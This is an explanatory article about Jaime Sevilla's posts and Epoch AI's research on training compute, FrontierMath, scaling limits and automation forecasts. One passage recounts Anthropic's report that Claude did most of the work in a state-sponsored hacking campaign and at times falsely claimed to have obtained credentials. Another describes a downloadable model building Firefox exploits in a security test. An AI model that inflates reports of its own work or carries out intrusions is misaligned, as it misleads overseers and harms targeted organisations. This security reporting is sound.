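# Jaime Sevilla's X account on compute trends, AI timelines and forecasting

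## The account and how it presents Epoch's research

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who forecasts how AI will develop. He is co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. He posts on X as @Jsevillamol. Epoch posts its findings from its own account, @EpochAIResearch. Sevilla shares some of them too, along with jokes, quick calculations about new models (such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3), personal forecasts of when AI will automate work, and arguments about how dangerous AI is.

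According to his *cv*, Sevilla took a double degree in mathematics and computer engineering in Madrid, then began a doctorate at Aberdeen on explaining the reasoning of Bayesian networks, a kind of probability model. He paused it in 2022, the year he and six others started Epoch. Epoch's founding announcement set the fairly narrow aim of clarifying when and how AI would arrive that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Two years later, TIME profiled him in *The Epoch AI Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024).

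The aim has since widened. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025), Sevilla described the mission as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. He called the institute "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, and wrote that it makes no policy recommendations. Its staff disagree with one another, sometimes to the point of leaving. One co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start the safety organisation Apollo Research, and another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Sevilla also wrote that Epoch encourages staff to offer personal opinions, so he can argue on X for a view about AI risk even though the institute itself does not.

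The separation is less clear when it comes to money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Epoch also keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks. Sevilla's posts about leading AI companies are therefore quite often about Epoch's past or present clients.

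His posts assume readers know a few terms. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to make a model, which involves repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to fit the training data. The largest training runs take well over 10^25 operations. Inference compute is the number of operations used to run the finished model for its users. It rises with the number of users and with how long the model works on each question. A frontier model is among the most capable or compute-intensive of its time, so GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is not one now.

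A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is "saturated" and researchers can no longer use it to distinguish between them. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the index that November with 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A median forecast is the date that a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to come before or after. Someone whose median is 2040 may still consider 2030 a serious possibility.

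### From notices to wisecracks

The record of posts used here is partial, and it leans towards those that other people thought worth quoting.

In April 2024 Sevilla posted a simple notice that Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of data about the field, had drawn on Epoch's research into the cost of training models. Epoch's list of collaborations supports this, as it includes a joint report with the AI Index on the cost of AI development. The 2024 Index estimated the cost of compute at about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These estimates were made outside the companies and cover only computing, so they understate the full cost of developing the models, which includes salaries and failed experiments.

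In other posts Sevilla assesses other people's evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to do an estimated 80 to 90% of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations. Sevilla called the report oversold. His view has some support in the report itself, where Anthropic conceded that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude at times claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. But a model can exaggerate its results and still do most of the work, so these admissions are stronger evidence against the campaign's success than against Claude's autonomy.

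His verdict was on one report and shouldn't be read as a view of AI's hacking abilities in general. A year later, his own institute was publishing evidence against such a view. Bogaart and colleagues described an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security patches that had not yet reached users, in an offline test environment and with no human input. The same approach failed against Chrome.

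Sevilla also posts jokes, such as a March 2026 quip about Anthropic's revenue and the company's dispute with the US defence department. Jokes shouldn't be held to the standard of a dataset, but they appear under the same name as the notices, so a reader who sees one in a round-up has to work out which kind of post it is.

### The o3 post

In the hardest case, Sevilla posted on Epoch's behalf about its own benchmark on the day a client used that benchmark to launch a product.

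Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. At launch, Epoch reported that current models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported a score of about 25%. The Obsolete Newsletter quoted Sevilla the same day as writing that the results were "far better than our team expected so soon after release" and that "AI has hit a wall, and smashed it through."

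The wall refers to several news reports that autumn, which suggested that making models like GPT-4 bigger no longer brought proportional gains. It is debatable whether o3 overcame this limit or avoided it, because much of its improvement came from using more inference compute on each question. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at the launch that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings" (test time is another name for inference). On a different benchmark, ARC-AGI, which consists of visual puzzles, o3 cost between $17 and thousands of dollars per problem, while a person would charge $5 to $10.

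The surprise seems genuine. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research and was not involved in the benchmark, told the newsletter that he had expected such a score to take more than a year. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems for at least several years. The result did not contradict his prediction, because FrontierMath also contained much easier problems, some at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, and a model could score 25% without solving any of the problems Tao meant.

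What most readers of the post did not know was how close OpenAI stood to the test.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, after which OpenAI commissioned Epoch to write 300 problems, which OpenAI owned. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 for which it would get only the problem statements. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

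Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who was paying. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. On 20 December, Epoch added a line to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say at that point who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them into online editors. Many did not know that the customer was an AI company. In mid-January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied there that the institute had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that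 OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

Besiroglu's reply described a holdout set, unseen by OpenAI, "that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had meanwhile written on Reddit that the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score. Glazer believed the score was legitimate, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it.

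On 23 January, Besiroglu and Sevilla published a fuller account, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. They conceded that the contract had barred them from naming the sponsor to contributors, but not from saying that it was an AI company. Epoch was therefore more responsible for the lapse than Besiroglu's first reply had suggested. In his June statement, Sevilla said more bluntly that Epoch had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

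*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of claims about human-level AI, had called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". A more interesting objection on LessWrong was that a promise not to train on the problems did not address the real concern. A company that holds a good test can run it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever design does best, so the test speeds up development even if none of its problems enter the training data. One commenter suspected that some contributors had thought they were building a warning system for dangerous capabilities.

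OpenAI denied having done this with o3. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called bruce quoted an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company downloaded FrontierMath long after freezing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version. If this is true, the objection does not apply to o3, but it could still apply to later models, whose developers had the problems from the start.

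### What is left of the 25%

None of this shows that Sevilla's surprise was feigned. He could have known that the customer had the answers, trusted it not to use them, and still been astonished by the result. But the quoted words didn't mention that Epoch had yet to check the score. A reader would naturally have thought Epoch was confirming it, when the customer had arranged the test, run it in-house and marked it. Sevilla, as director, was well placed to know this and could have said so in one more clause.

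Epoch ran its own test of o3 after the public release in April 2025, and the model scored around 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch story, attributed the gap mainly to compute, saying the 25% was probably an upper bound from a version of o3 that used more compute than the one OpenAI released. The jump that Sevilla celebrated was real, since the released model scored about five times the earlier best, but it was less than half as large as the announcement implied.

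Evidence on whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores came later and concerns later models. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the main set had 290 problems, and OpenAI lacked the solutions to 53 of them. Epoch had also added Tier 4, a set of 48 research-level problems, 28 of which OpenAI had seen. If access helped, OpenAI's models should do worse on the material Epoch had withheld.

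| Model and problem set | Problems OpenAI had in full | Problems Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set (Tiers 1–3) | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% solved | 55% solved |

The differences in the two rows go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. Results from an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, are consistent with this. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, it solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. This is decent evidence against crude memorisation but weaker evidence against the LessWrong objection, because a design that does well on the problems a company can see would probably do well on the hidden ones too.

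Errors in the benchmark's problems may have mattered more. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems fixed and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. Every o3 score, whether from OpenAI or Epoch, comes from the uncorrected test. Wrong answer keys usually lower a model's score, so o3 may have been somewhat better than either figure suggests, but nobody has published a corrected score for it.

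### FrontierMath now

Professors and postdocs wrote most of Tier 4's problems, each condensing weeks of research into a question that a computer can mark. Epoch suggested at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The best score at launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. It also solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was quite close to his own, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

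Sevilla promised in June 2025 that Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name the funders at release. OpenAI remains a client. It paid for the 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on checking answers to a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch now lists these contracts publicly and states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

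Epoch's latest test largely removes the need to keep answers secret, because its problems had no known answers at the outset. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom took 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and required a proof or disproof that the checking program Lean accepts. They gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

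## Training compute and the limits to its growth

On X, Sevilla most often repeats the claim that training compute for leading AI models grows by a factor of four to five each year. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so Epoch estimates it for each model, either from the model's size and the amount of training data or from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Epoch then plots the estimates against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the yearly growth rate.

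The figure goes back to February 2022, when Sevilla and several colleagues estimated the training compute of 123 models and divided the field's history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with Moore's law, the long-standing trend in how fast chips improve. Then researchers took up deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and the doubling time fell to about six months, or fourfold growth each year. From late 2015, companies also began to train some models with 10 to 100 times the compute of other models at the time.

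Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many estimates. Training compute for "notable" models, meaning highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used ones, had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, the factor was 5.3, slowing to 4.2 after 2018. The 4.2 figure excludes two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used most of their compute for simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3. Compute for large language models grew about fivefold a year after 2020, though the data are also consistent with sevenfold growth. "Four to five" is therefore a sensible summary of several estimates, but other defensible analytical choices give different numbers.

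Epoch also checked whether the rate would have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, growth of four to five times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10^25. This match is weaker evidence than a real forecast would be, because GPT-4 was in the data used to estimate the rate. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch would have picked a rate between three and seven times a year, and the top of the predicted range for GPT-4 would have been about ten times the bottom.

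Epoch AI's current headline figure is that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, although the regression behind it, on 428 models, gives 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. The doubling time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, which gives 5.6 months for a factor of 4.4. The doubling time is 6 months at four times a year and 5.2 months at five. This small difference compounds, so over six years the slower rate multiplies compute by about 4,100 and the faster one by about 15,600.

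Growth in training compute comes from increases in the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip. Epoch AI found that, among the largest models, these grew by factors of about 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer, because the methods used in a run of more than a year will be out of date by the end. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, the yearly growth in training compute would fall from a factor of 4.2 to about 2.7.

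### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, Sevilla worked out its training compute in a post:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of one. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network. Each token uses only 37 billion parameters, so only those count toward training compute.

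The 6 is the number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, takes twice as many, or four.

Sevilla compared the result with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and said V3 had used ten times less compute. Llama uses all its parameters for every token, so the same calculation gives 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 11 times as much as V3 used.

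The companies' own reports of chip time allow a separate check. Willison (2024), in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, compared the 2.788 million GPU hours reported for V3 with the 30.84 million for Llama, again a ratio of 11. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training.) Dividing the training operations by the chip time gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip for both models. Nvidia's H100, which Meta used, peaks at about 1,000 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, and a third of that is a normal rate for a large run. If DeepSeek had reported far fewer hours than it used, its chips would appear implausibly fast.

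The formula leaves out some of the work within the run, mainly the operations by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Epoch's database lists a slightly higher figure for V3, 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger omissions are outside the run: DeepSeek's experiments, its failed attempts, and the training of R1, a reasoning model whose skills DeepSeek partly transferred to V3. The much-quoted cost of $5.6 million also excludes this outside work, because it is only the GPU hours at $2 each.

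V3 scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch estimates took eight times as much compute to train. Better methods can substitute for a lot of hardware, so a forecast of compute alone will miss part of the growth in ability.

### Room to grow until 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run physically possible by 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study estimated four constraints separately.

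| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, linked sites across the US | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Fixed by the speed of each training step | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

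Latency constrains training because each step has to process data layer by layer and update the model before the next step can begin, and extra chips can't reduce the time this takes below a certain minimum. Developers can use more data per step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data barely improves the update.

Epoch expected power to run short first. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch also expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. US data centres were drawing around 20 gigawatts in total at the time.

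Few places can supply 6 gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), by Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, therefore presents a design for a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. Every site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of each batch of data, and the sites would pool their results over 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Processing a batch would take nearly 5 seconds and pooling the results about 0.22 seconds, so the distance would add less than 5% to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Sevilla and Troynikov thought companies would still prefer single campuses where available, because permits, repairs and scheduling are simpler.

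Their design assumes that engineers have already solved how to coordinate chips within each site, but other work from Epoch gives reason to doubt that. In *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimate that, with present technology and a three-month time limit, training runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP become inefficient because moving data between and within chips takes longer than the calculations. That threshold is a tenth of the 2030 projection and less than half of what the 23 sites would do in 100 days. Longer runs and better hardware would raise it, so the estimate doesn't refute the projection, but the projection depends on those improvements.

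### Training over the internet

A looser kind of decentralised training would pool the spare chips of volunteers and small companies over the ordinary internet. This matters for regulation because a government can monitor a few giant data centres much more easily than thousands of scattered machines. In November 2025 Sevilla posted about INTELLECT-3, a model from Prime Intellect, which works on this kind of training. But the company ran that project in a centralised setting, as he wrote the next month in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

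Prime Intellect trained an earlier model, INTELLECT-1, over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the formula from the DeepSeek post puts its training compute at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs over the internet have used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, but their compute has grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years.

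Slow connections are the obvious difficulty with training over the internet. With typical home upload speeds and no special techniques, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years. But researchers have found that machines can work independently for up to 500 steps before exchanging results, with only a small loss of quality, and can compress what they send. Sevilla concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but he doubted that anyone could gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have trained a model the size of GPT-4 in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion of hardware, as much as Bitcoin's, could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. He did not expect internet training to catch up with the frontier this decade.

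### Running out of text, and of money

Sevilla also co-wrote *Will we run out of data?* with Pablo Villalobos and others, which compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of human-written text. The first version, in 2022, projected that developers would use up high-quality text by about 2026. The 2024 revision estimated the stock of usable public text at around 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because it turned out that models can train on the same text several times with little loss.

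Mixture-of-experts models have since made the problem more pressing. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov pointed out that these models save compute but need more data for each active parameter, perhaps six times as much for a design like DeepSeek-V3's. He estimated that a 5 × 10^28 FLOP training run in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held about 40 trillion, which would provide only 200 trillion if repeated five times.

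So far the shortage has not shown up in results. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how well its base models predict code that was not in their training data. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as support from inside a closed lab for his view that pretraining still improves models. However, the measurements cover only code, and a company can improve its models' predictions with better methods as well as with more data.

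Nesov mainly argues that growth in compute depends on growth in spending. He compared the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one he expected OpenAI to have in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and calculated a 160-fold increase in speed, or 3.55 times a year. Most of the increase came from higher spending. He estimated the Abilene site's cost at $22 to 28 billion. If costs kept rising at the same pace, a leading cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought $140 billion was just about plausible and $770 billion was out of reach, unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

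One commenter objected that chip makers would cut their large profit margins in a slump and that chip production would keep expanding, so growth would fall to about 1.56 times a year. Nesov replied that eliminating nearly all of the margin would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Neither disputed that growth would drop sharply.

Epoch's own staff have come close to the same view. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You noted that OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power each year while the world's total had tripled. A company can do that only by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and OpenAI already had 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. Once the leading companies can no longer increase their share, quadrupling their computing power each year would require the industry to more than double its investment annually, from about $1 trillion in 2027.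 Josh You thought this feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the whole economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies was about to exceed the cash from their operations.

This does not contradict the 2030 study, which set aside the question of whether anyone would pay. But readers may well take a post about growth of "four to five times a year" as a forecast, and whether that forecast holds depends as much on investment as on electricity supply. Nesov's exception has become more likely since he wrote. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it was spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year.

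### GPT-5 and GPT-6

Each whole-number GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have used around 10^27 FLOP if the pattern had held. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described how this seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

Sevilla and three colleagues offered another explanation in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Training has two stages: pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, which shapes it for use. Developers used to spend about 100 times more on pre-training than on post-training. In 2024 they found that post-training a model to reason at length could make up for a tenfold cut in pre-training. In the article's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training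 and the new kind of post-training performs at least as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and the older kind, with $2 million spent on post-training in each case. OpenAI could have applied the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and the company was under pressure from competitors.

The article counted only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Sevilla and his colleagues also conceded that most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute, while the training compute of the largest models had grown about fivefold every year. The trend Sevilla posts about follows the largest models, which for a time were not clearly the best.

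They predicted that OpenAI would soon exhaust the easy gains from post-training, and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026, did take more. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reported that it was the largest training run in OpenAI's history, with pre-training on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. These were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), and each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s.

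The article's further suggestion that training compute would return to its old trend is harder to judge. If 100,000 Blackwell chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 9 × 10^26 operations, four times GPT-4.5's total. On the old trend of 4.4 times a year, compute would have grown ninefold in the 18 months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6. Doubling the length of the run or using 8-bit arithmetic would close the gap, so GPT-6 could be on the trend or well below it.

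### Demand for chips, and the supply

Companies also need chips for inference, and those chips cannot train new models at the same time. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download, if requests were short. Their estimate fell to 500 million for the very long requests common in AI coding, because the chips must keep rereading all the preceding text.

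They put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply grew 3.4 times. They concluded that a shortage was near, at least for long coding tasks, and that it would raise prices for the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The tenfold figure is the weak point because it comes from counts of tokens at Google and across the industry, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. If a growing share of the tokens comes from small models, demand for chips is growing more slowly than the number of tokens.

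The cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which fits the argument. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion and that customers still wanted more. Supply has since grown faster than Emberson and Sevilla assumed. In November Epoch found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, although raw computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold growth is still less than half of what Emberson and Sevilla estimated for demand.

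New capacity is also growing more slowly than training compute has. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about six times a year in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The record for the largest single data centre has grown somewhat faster, doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI.

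Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, because even the largest uses only a small share of it. GPT-6's cluster was equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, roughly 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. If runs kept growing 4.4 times a year through larger clusters alone, and the world's stock of chips grew 2.5 times a year, a single run would use a tenth of all AI chips after about four years. Epoch's 2030 study assumed that one company could gather between 10% and 40% of them.

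## When AI will automate work, and what it will do to the economy

In April 2025 Sevilla posted a list of his beliefs about AI risk, which opened with a forecast of "~full automation of society" by a median date of 2045, with very significant benefits by 2030. He was giving even odds that AI and robots would be able to do essentially all the work that people do by 2045. He did not say how close to "full" the automation had to be, or how he would count work that people keep for themselves by law or by choice.

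Sevilla's 2045 date isn't comparable with forecasts of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. AI in a data centre could meet that definition while people still laid bricks and nursed patients, because there weren't enough robots or employers had been slow to change. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2033 and still agree with Sevilla's date.

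### How he gets to a date

In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (October 2024), Daniel Filan asked Sevilla whether AI that could take over scientific research was five years away or fifty. Sevilla answered by estimating how much computation it would take to train, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). He thought 10^26 FLOP was probably too little, because models trained with close to that amount already existed, and 10^40 was probably more than enough, because the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that this much computation could rerun human evolution. For AI that could work as a colleague, he spread his probability roughly evenly over the powers of ten from 10^26 to 10^36.

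He expected the largest training run to reach about 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade and growth to slow after that. Taken literally, this gives a 30% chance that the largest run in 2030 is big enough, and a 50% chance once runs reach 10^31 FLOP. But he warned that nobody really knows which abilities appear at which scale.

In the September 2025 podcast *Forecasting AI progress until 2040*, Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, who leads Epoch's work on data and trends, forecast when AI will automate work. In the scenario they consider most likely, AI writes essentially all code by 2030 and has done most of the work on at least one famous problem in mathematics or physics. AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and US economic growth rises from 2% to perhaps 4%. By about 2035, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and growth reaches 10%. Robots take a few years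 longer, and by about 2040 machines can replace nearly all human labour. Sevilla and Edelman declined to forecast beyond that point.

One of the two, apparently Edelman, said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. A proof made with AI came 14 months later, in November 2026.

These dates, which are earlier than 2045, are modes (the single most likely dates) rather than medians. If many things could delay progress and only a few could speed it up, the median falls later than the mode. Sevilla said near the end of the podcast that his own median was later than the story, potentially by a decade. Adding a decade puts his median for automating cognitive work at around 2045 and all work at around 2050, so he didn't really bring his April forecast forward in the podcast. He does not appear to have published a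 new date since.

Sevilla's colleagues Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who both worked at Epoch at the time, had the same data but disagreed widely about when US growth would exceed 5%. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Barnett's median date between 2035 and 2040 and Erdil's between 2055 and 2060.

### Why growth might reach 10%, or 30%

In the podcast, Sevilla used the rule of thumb that AI has to take over about 1% of the tasks people do to add one percentage point to growth in a given year. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would then mean automating 8% of tasks every year. Epoch estimates that only about 30% of US working time goes on tasks that people can do entirely remotely. At that rate, AI would automate all of those tasks in less than four years and would then need robots to go further, which fits Sevilla's remark that 10% growth could last "a few years".

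Explosive growth is a much larger claim. Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* (January 2025) defines it as growth of at least 30% a year, averaged over five years. Tamay Besiroglu recalled on the podcast that when he mentioned 30% a year to a development economist, the economist asked if he meant per decade.

The argument for it is that the supply of workers limits economic growth, and AI could remove that limit. A country can save and build more machines, but it cannot double its workforce in a year, so it eventually has too few people to run the extra machines. In an outside review for Epoch, the economist Ben Golub described AI as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate.

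Sevilla and eight colleagues built this idea into a computer model, which they documented in *GATE* (2025). The model follows money through the economy in a loop:

1. Spending on chips and research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Some of it goes to training. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks, which the model ranks from simple to complex.
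3. The rest runs the trained AI as "digital workers". Their number on each task is the compute assigned to it, divided by the compute needed to match one person.
4. People, digital workers and ordinary capital together produce output, and part of it pays for more chips and research.

The loop's speed depends heavily on how well plentiful work on one task can make up for scarce work on another. GATE treats tasks as complements, just as a hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs surgeons. The parameter ρ, −0.65 by default, sets how strongly tasks depend on each other. Unlimited digital workers on a share f of tasks multiply the economy's total labour input by (1 − f)^(1/ρ). If displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, it is multiplied again by 1/(1 − f).

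| Share of tasks automated | Labour input if displaced workers stop working | Labour input if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.9 times today's | 2.8 times |
| Half | 2.9 times | 5.8 times |
| Nine tenths | 35 times | 345 times |

Most of the economic gain from automation comes near the end, when the last few tasks are automated. So two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 but expect very different economies in 2040.

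GATE's numbers are hard to believe. On its default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. The hosts of the economics podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* described "practically falling out of our chairs" at that figure. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the model's ideal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, which is more than a fifth of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

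The investment is so high because GATE assumes a single planner who knows what AI will become and spends whatever is best for everyone in the long run. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who is certain that AI can do their jobs will invest huge sums to automate them sooner. Edelman suggested that real investors, who lack that certainty, put in roughly ten times AI's current revenue, and that each tenfold expansion takes a year longer than the one before. With revenue in the tens of billions, her rule gives hundreds of billions for 2025, much closer to what companies were planning.

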